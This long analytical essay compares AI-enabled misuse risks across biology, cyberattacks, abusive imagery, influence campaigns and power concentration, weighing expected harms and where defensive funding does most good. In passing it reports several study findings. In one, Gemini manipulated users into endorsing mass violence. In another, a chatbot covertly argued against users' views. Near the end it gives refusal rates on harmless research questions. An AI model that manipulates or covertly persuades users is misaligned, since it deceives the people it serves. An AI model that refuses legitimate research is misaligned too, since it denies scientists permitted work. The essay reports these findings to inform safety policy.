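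In a small experiment reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent 101 people emails meant to make them click a link. About 54% clicked when AI had researched the person and written the message, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary junk mail. AI therefore matched an expert at a fraction of the cost. An attacker would still need to take further steps to turn a click into stolen money, just as someone with a good laboratory procedure would to make a virus.

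Fraud and hacking are also merging. India's computer emergency team warned in November 2026 that AI-assisted attackers were abusing companies' trusted payment processes to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). Counting such a case as both fraud and hacking will overstate the total.

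### Abusive images

AI's role is much clearer in fake abusive images because AI produces the image itself, although these images are hard to count. People could already make them with editing software, but that took skill and time, which a pupil with a "nudify" app doesn't need.

America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found existing abuse images in data it had gathered for training AI. The 2025 total is therefore almost useless as a measure of how many abuse images people are making with AI.

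Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts examine the material themselves, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The analysts see only what they find or receive, so the true number is certainly higher. UNICEF used surveys to estimate in early 2026 that pictures of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Surveys of children also have errors, but this estimate includes pictures that never reach the police. If the estimate is even roughly right, AI-made sexual imagery of children is the misuse with the best evidence that the harm is widespread and that AI is the main cause.

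### Influence campaigns

Experiments give conflicting impressions of how well AI persuades people. AISI and Oxford University ran the most striking one, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026). AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. People gave real money, so the donation result reflects what they did rather than polite answers to a questionnaire. It may also be as relevant to fraud as to politics, since a scammer's main task is to persuade people to hand over money.

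Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to a secret campaign in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

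The results are compatible if AI persuades well only when somebody discusses the subject with it. In experiments, researchers pay people to do so. A network of fake accounts has to attract readers first, and using AI to write the posts doesn't solve that problem. A covert shift of one point might still matter in a close vote if enough people used the chatbot, but only someone who controlled a popular chatbot, such as a government or a company's owner, could attempt it. So the evidence that AI has made influence campaigns much more harmful is weaker than the evidence for hacking or abusive images. In some ways it resembles the evidence for biology. In both cases, AI has shown impressive ability in tests, but there is little sign of it in the world.

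### The argument from present harm

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, makes the case for putting present harm first. It names crime, false information and threats to critical systems as the most pressing concerns because they already do damage, and finds that the conditions for a catastrophe remain poorly understood. It still recommends tests and limits before release where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, along with fast responses to frequent harms.

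Critics of this argument reply that visible harm draws attention by itself. Victims complain, newspapers report it, and companies pay to protect their profits, so the next dollar may do more good on a danger that nobody can see. In the formula for marginal value, k/F, evidence of harm is evidence only about k. If AI doubled the harm from hacking and spending on defence doubled in response, k and F would both double and the next dollar would be worth the same as before.

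Events in 2026 partly support this. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. A week later, OpenAI pledged $1bn to cyber defenders. Yet the letter was mostly about future attacks, and AI's biological risks attracted attention in 2023 although no one had been harmed, so influential people can evidently draw attention to a danger before it does any harm.

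Victims with little money, such as small water utilities and schoolchildren, can also get little help even when the harm is visible. The objection therefore applies most strongly to spending more on companies that already protect themselves.

Defenders also learn what works from real attacks. The NCSC can see that intruders exploit missing login checks and exposed passwords, so it can tell organisations to fix those first. A regulator can compare losses from bank transfers before and after it makes banks repay victims. People working on biosecurity get almost no such feedback. If a year passes without an attack, nobody can tell whether the AI companies' blocks prevented one, whether a DNA supplier turned the attacker away or whether nobody tried.

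Defenders can learn from past cyberattacks, which gives a funder firmer grounds for expecting results from cyber defence, though the lessons can go out of date. The Russian group rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, making the lesson from each detection obsolete. Learning from attacks also requires attacks small enough to recover from. Swiss companies could report their break-ins within days and repair the damage, but an outbreak might do irreparable harm before a health ministry learned which DNA supplier had skipped its checks.

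## Whether the worst biological case outweighs the others

The third premise of the argument for biosecurity is that the worst biological case is worse than the worst case of any other misuse. This is very probably true when measured in deaths. Covid-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, while the most expensive single cyberattack so far cost about $10bn. But no terrorist has come close to causing an outbreak on that scale, so a ranking by expected harm depends on how likely such an attack is. The historical record is compatible with an added chance of 1 in 100 a year, which would put the expected harm from biology above most estimates for cyber, and with 1 in 10,000, which would put it below them.

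### Why an outbreak could be worse

Unlike a bomb, which does its damage once, a contagious disease keeps spreading. If each infected person infects two others, the twentieth round of infection includes about a million people. If each infects only 0.8 others on average, the outbreak dies out after about five cases for every person infected at the start. Many of the agents that governments worry about spread this weakly or, like anthrax, hardly pass between people at all. An attacker could therefore succeed at every step and still cause harm closer to that of a bombing than a pandemic. Even for viruses chosen to cause an epidemic, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives an attack only about a 20% chance of "taking off".

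Software can also spread by itself. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, reached companies around the world within hours. But people can usually repair the damage malware does, while they can't reverse the deaths a pathogen causes. After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days.

Grey and Segerie relay a stronger version of this point, that humanity can't learn from a catastrophe it doesn't survive. This argument applies only to extinction or permanent collapse. Europe recovered from the Black Death, for example, even though it killed a third of the population.

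People can also stop outbreaks. In 2003, health workers ended the SARS epidemic within months without a vaccine, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. The same containment measures slowed Covid-19 but did not stop it. These measures make the worst case less likely but do not rule it out.

Many people worry most that a handful of attackers might do worldwide harm. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could already engineer a dangerous virus without being stopped, and that a sufficiently capable AI coach would raise the number to about 981,000. Righetti also assumes that fewer than one in a million capable people would try in any year. A contagious disease could reach the attacker's own family and supporters, which should deter most people with a political aim but would not deter someone who wanted as many deaths as possible.

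### The record of attacks and outbreaks

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass death, and it had money, laboratories and trained scientists. It tried several times in the early 1990s to spread biological agents, but no deaths are known to have resulted. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway did kill people, but it used sarin, a chemical weapon. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States to a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trained insider rather than a novice.

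| Event | Deaths | Financial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological attempts, early 1990s | None known | Small |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo, 1995 | 14 | Not comparable |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5, with 17 more people ill | About $1bn |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None confirmed | About $10bn |
| Covid-19 | About 15 million in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate | About $14tn by 2024, by an International Monetary Fund projection |
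| Influenza, 1918 | 50 to 100 million | Not comparable |

Covid-19 and the 1918 influenza are included only to show scale, since neither was an attack. Without them, the record for biology is small, and cyberattacks have cost more. The case for biology depends on an attacker one day causing a pandemic on that scale.

Governments have done more harm with biological weapons than terrorists have. Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, and some historians put the deaths in the hundreds of thousands. That was a state programme with thousands of staff, so it is better evidence of the harm biological weapons can do than of what a few people can do with them.

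The lack of a terrorist pandemic offers limited reassurance. If the true chance had been 1% a year for the past 50 years, the probability of seeing no such attack would still have been about 60%. Even at 6% a year, it would have been about 1 in 20. The record is strong evidence against claims that such attacks were already likely each year, but it provides little evidence on whether the yearly chance was 1% or 0.01%.

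### Attacks on critical infrastructure

Hackers could also kill people by cutting off power, water or hospital services. A ransomware attack on a London pathology company in 2024 delayed blood tests, and a hospital trust later named the delay as one factor in a patient's death. A larger attack could cause many such deaths at once.

A catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, according to a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe listed in *Threat Modeling* by GovAI, an AI policy research group. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused. In December 2015, for example, hackers left about 225,000 customers in Ukraine without power for up to six hours, and engineers restored it by switching equipment by hand.

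A week's output from 100 million Americans is worth a little under $200bn. The number of deaths would depend on the weather and on backup power. When the Texas grid failed in freezing weather in February 2021, with no attacker involved, about 4.5 million homes lost power and the state counted 246 deaths. At the same death rate per person affected, a blackout affecting 100 million people would kill about 2,000. That would be a national disaster, but a much smaller one than Covid-19.

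The main reason to doubt this estimate is that the damage might not stop at the grid. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes biological and similar weapons as causing harm directly, as when somebody releases an agent and people fall ill. In tightly connected systems, by contrast, small failures can set off others that nobody foresaw. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights, though nobody intended harm. It is therefore hard to set an upper limit on the damage from a cyberattack, even if a plausible figure is much lower than for a pandemic.

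Smaller attacks on infrastructure already happen. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists ransoms of $4.4m from the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and $19m from a law firm in 2026, and notes that disruption and recovery add to the cost. Colonial shut its pipeline for several days, which led to fuel shortages on the American east coast. Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 4% chance that a state would use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country by July 2026, and it did not happen. That is weak evidence of whether the forecast was accurate, and no evidence of how likely a week-long blackout is.

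### A year's expected harm

One way to compare AI misuse risks is by expected harm in dollars a year, counting only the harm AI adds. For biology, Righetti considers one case, in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. Righetti estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% without further safeguards. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Righetti values 12,000 deaths at about $100bn, or roughly $8m each.

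For cyber, estimating a yearly total makes more sense than estimating a single event. A low figure of $5bn fits GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which concludes that self-spreading malware could add billions of dollars of damage a year if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers find the best kind of software exploit. A high figure of $250bn is half of the $500bn global estimate for cybercrime. The 50% share is based on Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey in which the median expert expected losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be about 52% higher if AI advances rapidly than if it advances slowly.

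| | Low inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: added chance per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 120 |
| Biology: deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Biology: added harm per year | $80m | $680bn |
| Cyber: added harm per year | $5bn | $250bn |

The low chance for biology is a made-up figure meant to represent a sceptic's view. Cyber misuse does about 60 times as much harm as biological misuse with the low inputs, but biological misuse does nearly three times as much as cyber with the high inputs. The range for biology is far wider because both of its inputs are so uncertain.

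If an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, the loss would be about $20tn. The expected yearly loss from AI's effect on biological risk would then exceed the low cyber figure if AI added more than 1 in 4,000 to the yearly chance of such an epidemic. It would exceed the $68bn that Anterola and colleagues estimate for public access to a model like Mythos Preview if AI added more than about 1 in 300, and the high cyber figure if AI added more than 1 in 80.

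Righetti estimates that an AI that gave beginners a great deal of practical help would add about 1 in 120 to the risk. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work had a median closer to 1 in 200. Either figure would put biology above the low and middle estimates for cyber and below the high one. But the one sizeable laboratory trial found that the models of 2025 had at most a modest effect, and the conditions assumed in the cyber estimates look closer to being met. On the other hand, Righetti leaves out attacks by states and larger groups, and an AI that also helped to discover new viruses would raise expected deaths from 14,000 a year to about 50,000.

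The comparison also depends on the value placed on a life. At $8m a death, the American blackout would cost about a hundredth as much as the 2.5-million-death epidemic, so it would need to be about a hundred times as likely to do the same expected harm. A lower value would narrow that gap. This calculation also leaves out the insurance argument, which favours giving biology more weight.

### What forecasters expect

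Few forecasts treat biology and cyber separately, and those that do use different thresholds. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the laboratory trial's result, which suggests that evidence can settle part of this dispute.

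In 2025, GovAI ran a pilot survey on the chance of a computer worm causing at least $10bn of damage in 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI had made the best exploits widely available. Expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

A computer worm that does $10bn of damage is much more likely than an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, but at $8m a death, the epidemic is 80 times as costly. Raising the epidemic's annual probability from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore adds about $10bn of expected harm a year, and more if some epidemics kill far more than 100,000. This is broadly similar to the worm estimate, so these surveys don't support the view that one danger is much greater than the other.

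Forecasters see cyberattacks as a leading cause of smaller AI disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, held in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100bn of damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70%. They most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as likely causes, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. But 50 deaths is a very low threshold compared with $100bn of damage, so this ranking is weak evidence about the worst cases.

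In the same survey, the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The question did not distinguish an engineered pandemic from AI systems escaping control. A 2022 tournament asked about biology, AI and nuclear weapons separately. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both the 80 experts and the 89 superforecasters thought biology the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and its "AI" category covered far more than misuse. Still, its forecasters disagreed with people who put biology first because of extinction risk.

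### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The largest recent attempt to compare AI risks is the study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming no new precautions and then assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

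| Category | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions (95% interval) | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

Only the second row is purely about misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from AI systems that act against their users' wishes. "False information" means errors that an AI spreads inadvertently, and deliberate propaganda had its own category.

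Even the second row can't be used to rank biology against cyber, because it combines both with autonomous military weapons, so experts who feared drones could have given the same answer as experts who feared viruses.

A further problem is that the scale counts both more than a million deaths and a financial loss of $100bn as catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, which led the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when an event did several kinds of harm. A computer worm that cost $100bn and killed nobody would therefore rank with a pandemic that killed ten million people. Taken literally, the two thresholds imply a value of $100,000 per life, about an eightieth of Righetti's figure. At that value, the 2.5-million-death epidemic would be a loss of $250bn, and AI would have to add 2% a year to its probability to match even the low estimate for cyber.

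Some experts may also have understood the question differently. One wrote that cyberattacks already caused more damage than the catastrophic level, which this expert took to be $20bn a year (presumably $100bn spread over five years). On that reading, a catastrophe was practically certain, so the 21% average must combine very different ideas of what counts as one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They also warn that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than proven forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

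When all the experts in the study chose their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the highest share for any category. The study is better evidence that experts are seriously worried about this whole category than that any one danger in it deserves the most money.

### Power concentration as a rival priority

Power centralisation came second on that list, with 23.5%. Some people think it deserves more concern than biology or cyber, because a government or company with the best AI could use it to take or keep control of a country. That would be misuse if done deliberately. Grey and Segerie class a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, along with extinction, but an engineered pandemic that humanity recovers from as only catastrophic.

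Rulers have always needed other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike. Saeri and colleagues cite an analysis of how AI could weaken all these checks by replacing the people involved. A pandemic ends when enough people are immune or dead, but a regime that no longer needed its subjects might last indefinitely.

Forecasters take the milder versions seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. That is far higher than any published estimate of the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, though a yearly chance of 1% would add up to about 13% over about 14 years. Democracies also fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and voters have often reversed a slide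 towards authoritarian rule.

The Delphi study's 18% figure is weaker support than it appears, because the category also covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert could assign a high score out of concern about inequality without expecting a coup. The case for putting power concentration first therefore depends mainly on the argument about permanence. That argument is a good reason not to treat biology as the only misuse with an extreme worst case.

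Concerns about biological misuse and about coups can also conflict. Some precautions against biological misuse, such as restricting the most capable models to vetted users, let a few companies and governments decide who gets access. Someone who fears a coup more than a virus might prefer precautions that give nobody that kind of control, such as better ventilation and stocks of masks.

### Whether tiny chances should decide

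A common objection to worst-case arguments is that a large enough loss can make any probability seem important. An outbreak that killed 100 million people would be a loss of $800tn at $8m a death. If the chance of such an outbreak is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected harm is $8bn a year, more than the low estimate for cyber. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected harm is $80m a year. No evidence can distinguish between these two probabilities, so the comparison with cyber depends on which one is assumed. Someone could make the same argument for cyber by imagining a worm that destroys the world's financial records.

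One response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but what falls below it depends on how people divide up time and effort. A chance of 1 in 100,000 a year is about 1 in 1,000 over a century. Most single precautions also have only a tiny chance of preventing an epidemic. A grant that cut a yearly risk of 1 in 200 by a thousandth would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of doing so in any one year. A strict cut-off could reject every such grant, even if a thousand of them together would remove most of the risk.

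A better response is that the main estimates for biology, about 0.1% to 1.5% a year, aren't tiny. Roughly 1 in 400 American homes has a fire each year, and people reasonably insure against that. At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one epidemic in 20 years is almost 10%. The main difference is that insurers have millions of past fires to count, while forecasters of biological attacks have almost no past cases.

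The objection therefore weakens arguments based on extinction much more than it weakens concern about an attack that kills a few million people. A cautious funder could exclude extinction and assume a worst case on the scale of Covid-19. Biosecurity would still have a serious claim on money for AI misuse, but the size of the worst case would no longer be enough to rank it above cyber defence. The funder would also have to compare how likely each kind of attack is.

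## Whether extra effort would do more in biosecurity than elsewhere

A large expected loss justifies spending only if the spending reduces it. The fourth premise of the case for biosecurity is that a given effort would remove a larger share of the biological risk than of the other risks. People often support this premise by comparing vaccines with software fixes. Scientists need months to make a vaccine, whereas programmers can fix many software flaws within days. Software owners also have a reason to pay for fixes to their own products, but a whole population's protection has no owner with the same reason to pay for it.

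The contrast is broadly accurate, but half of it counts against the premise, because slow and difficult remedies make a problem less tractable. Only the half about payment suggests that cheap, useful work in biosecurity remains undone.

### Who pays for defence

A bank that buys better security gets most of the benefit itself. But a company that makes a vaccine against a virus nobody has released has no customers, and everyone the vaccine might protect can let someone else pay. Markets supply too little of products like this, so governments and charities have to pay for them or go without.

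Zaremba applies similar reasoning within cyber defence for the OpenAI Foundation. Large companies can spend heavily on their own systems, so the foundation expects to put much of its cyber funding into organisations that have less money and would adopt AI defences more slowly. This implies, however, that many cyber defenders can't pay for their own protection either. *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (Axios, 2026) reports that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, staff and time to protect themselves. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in July 2026 hackers with suspected links to Iran attacked water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 American states, locking many operators out of their networks and causing several temporary water shutoffs.

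In December 2021, programmers around the world rushed to fix a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that a handful of volunteers maintained and many companies had built into their products. The companies profited from Log4j, but few had paid for its upkeep.

The argument about payment therefore applies more to the difference between rich and poor defenders than to the difference between cyber and biology. Quick fixes also help less than the contrast implies, because somebody has to install them. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. A subsidised AI model may help a water utility find flaws in its systems sooner, but Axios notes that many such organisations also need more workers who understand the physical equipment.

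### Five ways to reduce the biological risk

A measure that halves the chance of success at any one step in an attack also halves the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, at least for attackers who need that step. Other measures reduce the harm once an outbreak has begun.

| Measure | Where it acts | Helps against natural outbreaks? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in AI models | Planning and advice | No | Other models that answer anyway |
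| DNA synthesis screening | Getting materials | No, though it may prevent some accidents | Suppliers that don't screen |
| Early detection | The first weeks of spread | Yes | Few places sampled |
| Protective equipment and clean air | Spread between people | Yes, if the disease is airborne | Little evidence at scale |
| Medical countermeasures | Illness, and sometimes spread | Yes | Months of delay for a new pathogen |

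DNA synthesis screening has the most developed cost-benefit estimate. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies with current practice over ten years. It estimates that voluntary guidance would bring a net benefit of €193m a year, conditions on EU research funding about €1.1bn, and a law covering the whole market about €4.6bn. The law would avoid about €6 of losses for each €1 it cost, which implies costs of roughly €0.9bn a year.

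The benefits of screening grow faster than its coverage because an attacker can try more than one supplier. Suppose an attacker approaches five suppliers at random and every supplier that screens refuses the order. If 80% of suppliers screen, the chance that all five refuse is 33%. At 90% it is 59%, and at 99% it is 95%. A determined attacker would do better by looking for suppliers that don't screen.

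RAND Europe assumes a supplier spends €100 checking each order its software flags, and mentions companies that put the cost of checking a customer at $20. Free screening tools have lowered the cost of compliance, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance*. Checks could also lead to lost research if they delay projects or drive them out of the EU.

The sixfold return depends on the probability of a serious incident, which nobody knows. If the true risk were less than a sixth of the risk assumed in the model, the law would cost more than it saved. Only part of the benefit comes from preventing misuse, because the total also includes accidents that screening would prevent. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of biosecurity, commissioned the study, which is a reason to check the assumptions closely but not to dismiss the result.

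Besides the suppliers that don't screen, the main technical weakness is that many screening systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn that AI tools can produce sequences that look different but do the same thing. In one set of tests they describe, every AI agent outperformed the median human expert at tasks that included evading screening. But defenders can patch some of these weaknesses. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and several screening providers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned toxins had evaded existing software, and that after an update the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

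**Early detection** gives everyone more time to respond. SecureBio reads the genetic fragments in wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing in advance which germs to look for, so it could detect an engineered virus that matches nothing on a list. The OpenAI Foundation has given it $17.2m, which SecureBio intends to use to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three.

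Saving eleven days would let officials act when there are about a thirteenth as many cases if infections double every three days, or about a third as many if they double every week. This assumes the virus has already reached a place where somebody takes samples, and that officials act on the alarm. The grant will add nasal swabs in three more cities, but SecureBio says robust protection for a whole country would take significantly more money. SecureBio has so far shown that the method can find pathogens, but not that it can find them fast enough to stop an outbreak.

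**Protective equipment and clean air** work against any airborne disease, including one that nobody has identified. If each infected person would otherwise infect two others, cutting transmission by more than half makes the outbreak shrink. Ordinary masks are unlikely to do that alone. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% of people, and symptomatic Covid-19 infections fell by about 9%. Better equipment protects each wearer more. American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-mask respirator cuts the amount of airborne contaminants a worker inhales by 90%.

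Respirators may be most useful for keeping essential workers at their jobs. At an assumed $30 each, reusable respirators for ten million workers would cost $300m, excluding storage and fitting. Coefficient Giving has supported an organisation that works on respirator stockpiles.

For indoor air, the basic principle is simple:

Concentration of virus in a room ≈ rate at which people breathe it out ÷ rate at which clean air replaces it

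Doubling the supply of clean air, through ventilation, filters or germ-killing light, roughly halves the amount of virus in a well-mixed room. It does less to protect two people talking face to face. The owner of a building pays for the equipment while its visitors get most of the benefit, so this is another good that markets supply poorly. Coefficient Giving has asked applicants for cheap room units and for simple ways to measure how far filters and ultraviolet light reduce microbes. The continuing need for such measurements suggests that people are more enthusiastic about this equipment than the evidence so far justifies.

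**Medical countermeasures** have the best record of saving lives. Watson and colleagues estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. But the first fully tested vaccine was authorised almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, and by then more than 1.5 million people had died. Governments can stockpile drugs and vaccines for known threats, but this is expensive and would not help against a new one.

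**Safeguards in AI models** act at the earliest step. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on *BioTIER*, a SecureBio set of 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, refused 5.6%, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half. One developer's strictness therefore gives little protection against a person who tries a different chatbot.

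That overstates the failure somewhat, because Marshall and colleagues measured whether a model answered, not whether it answered correctly, and the permissive models are mostly older or weaker. Strict developers still deny an attacker the best help. Developers can also improve quickly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the questions in May 2026 and 73.5% in July, while answering harmless questions about as often as before. But the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell by 15 percentage points.

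Developers of specialised biological models have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The makers of Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect people. This made misuse harder, but other researchers retrained the model on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity, according to Chan and colleagues.

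### What another million dollars would have to achieve

None of this evidence shows how much the next dollar would reduce the danger. It is easier to calculate how much harm the spending would have to prevent to pay for itself. The last column of the table gives this break-even point for $1m, as a share of the harm that AI adds in one year. The table uses the earlier estimates of that harm, with a middle case for biology of a 1 in 200 yearly chance of a $20tn epidemic.

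| Estimate | Harm that AI adds per year | Share that $1m must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, low | $80m | 1 in 80 |
| Biology, middle | $100bn | 1 in 100,000 |
| Biology, high | $680bn | 1 in 680,000 |
| Cyber, low | $5bn | 1 in 5,000 |
| Cyber, middle | $68bn | 1 in 68,000 |
| Cyber, high | $250bn | 1 in 250,000 |

On the middle estimates, the two requirements are close, so the choice between biology and cyber depends on tractability. On the low estimates, biosecurity spending against AI misuse is nearly hopeless. The $17.2m for early detection would have to prevent more than a fifth of a year's harm, which a pilot in a few cities can't do. On the middle estimate, it would have to prevent about 1 in 6,000 of that harm, which seems within reach if the pilot leads to a larger system. OpenAI's $1bn pledge to cyber defenders, taken at face value, would have to prevent about 1.5% of the harm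 in the middle cyber estimate.

These calculations leave out natural outbreaks. If a pandemic as costly as Covid-19, at about $14tn, came once every 50 years, the expected loss would be $280bn a year, nearly three times the middle estimate for AI-assisted attacks. Most of the value of vaccines, clean air and early detection would then come from protecting against natural disease. That makes them better investments for society, but it is also a good reason for health ministries to pay most of the cost. A funder with money only for AI misuse has a stronger case for funding screening, which health ministries may overlook because it does nothing against natural outbreaks.

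Small sums can also achieve visible results against other misuse. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes a test in which the non-profit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when someone made it directly. After the disclosure, Google built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This resembles the improvement in Gemini's answers on biology, and nobody knows how much harm either change prevented.

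There is therefore decent support for the claim that extra effort would do more in biosecurity than elsewhere for some measures, but little for biosecurity as a whole. Universal DNA screening looks like a good use of extra effort because the tools exist, the costs are modest and the remaining gap is specific. A new vaccine programme may be worth more in total, but an extra $1m would hardly change it. Some cyber defence work, such as fixing known flaws at utilities that can't afford staff, is similarly good value, and its funders can check sooner whether it worked.

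### Older gaps and weaker safeguards inside companies

Attention to AI could make biosecurity worse if it took officials' time and effort away from more useful work. CSET points out that even non-experts can already cause biological harm without AI. It favours layers of protection, such as monitoring certain materials and training researchers better.

But four of the five measures work just as well against an attacker who has never used a chatbot. CSET's objection applies mainly to tests and safeguards for AI models. Concern about AI has also brought new money to older problems. The grant for early detection came from the OpenAI Foundation, which also wants its biosecurity work to help prepare for natural outbreaks. It is harder to tell whether officials are spending more time on these problems too.

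Another worry is that AI companies will relax their own safeguards as outside defenses improve. Their staff might feel safer releasing a riskier model, or a company might point to a grant when critics ask why it hasn't done more. The second seems more likely. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so the company could easily take credit for grants the foundation made.

The companies would have to relax their precautions a good deal to cancel the benefit of early detection. If early detection reduced the damage from an average attack by 10%, the chance of an attack would have to rise by about 11% to return the expected harm to its old level. A $17.2m pilot gives a company little reason to take that risk, because it would still face lawsuits, regulation and disgrace if its model helped to start an epidemic. A complete national defence might give companies more reason to relax,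 but it would also make the same lapse much less harmful.

The grant also creates a conflict of interest, because SecureBio tests OpenAI's models. SecureBio says that the money can go only to its detection work, which has separate leadership and budgets from its AI testing team, and that the grant doesn't limit what it may publish. Those precautions are sensible, but SecureBio's judgement might still soften gradually, so it helps that it isn't the only outside tester.

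### What refused questions cost science

A safeguard that blocks a terrorist's question may also block a vaccine researcher's. Three studies published between May and July 2026 measured how often this happens, with very different results:

| Study | What the models had to do | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 144 harmless questions, many close to dangerous subjects | Under 2% for most of 52 models, and 11 to 24% for the most guarded |
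| BioSecBench-Refusal | 61 research tasks adapted from published work | 7 to 74% across 16 set-ups |
| RefusalBench | 141 protein-design requests, a third of them with clear potential for misuse | 0.1 to 94.6% across 19 models |

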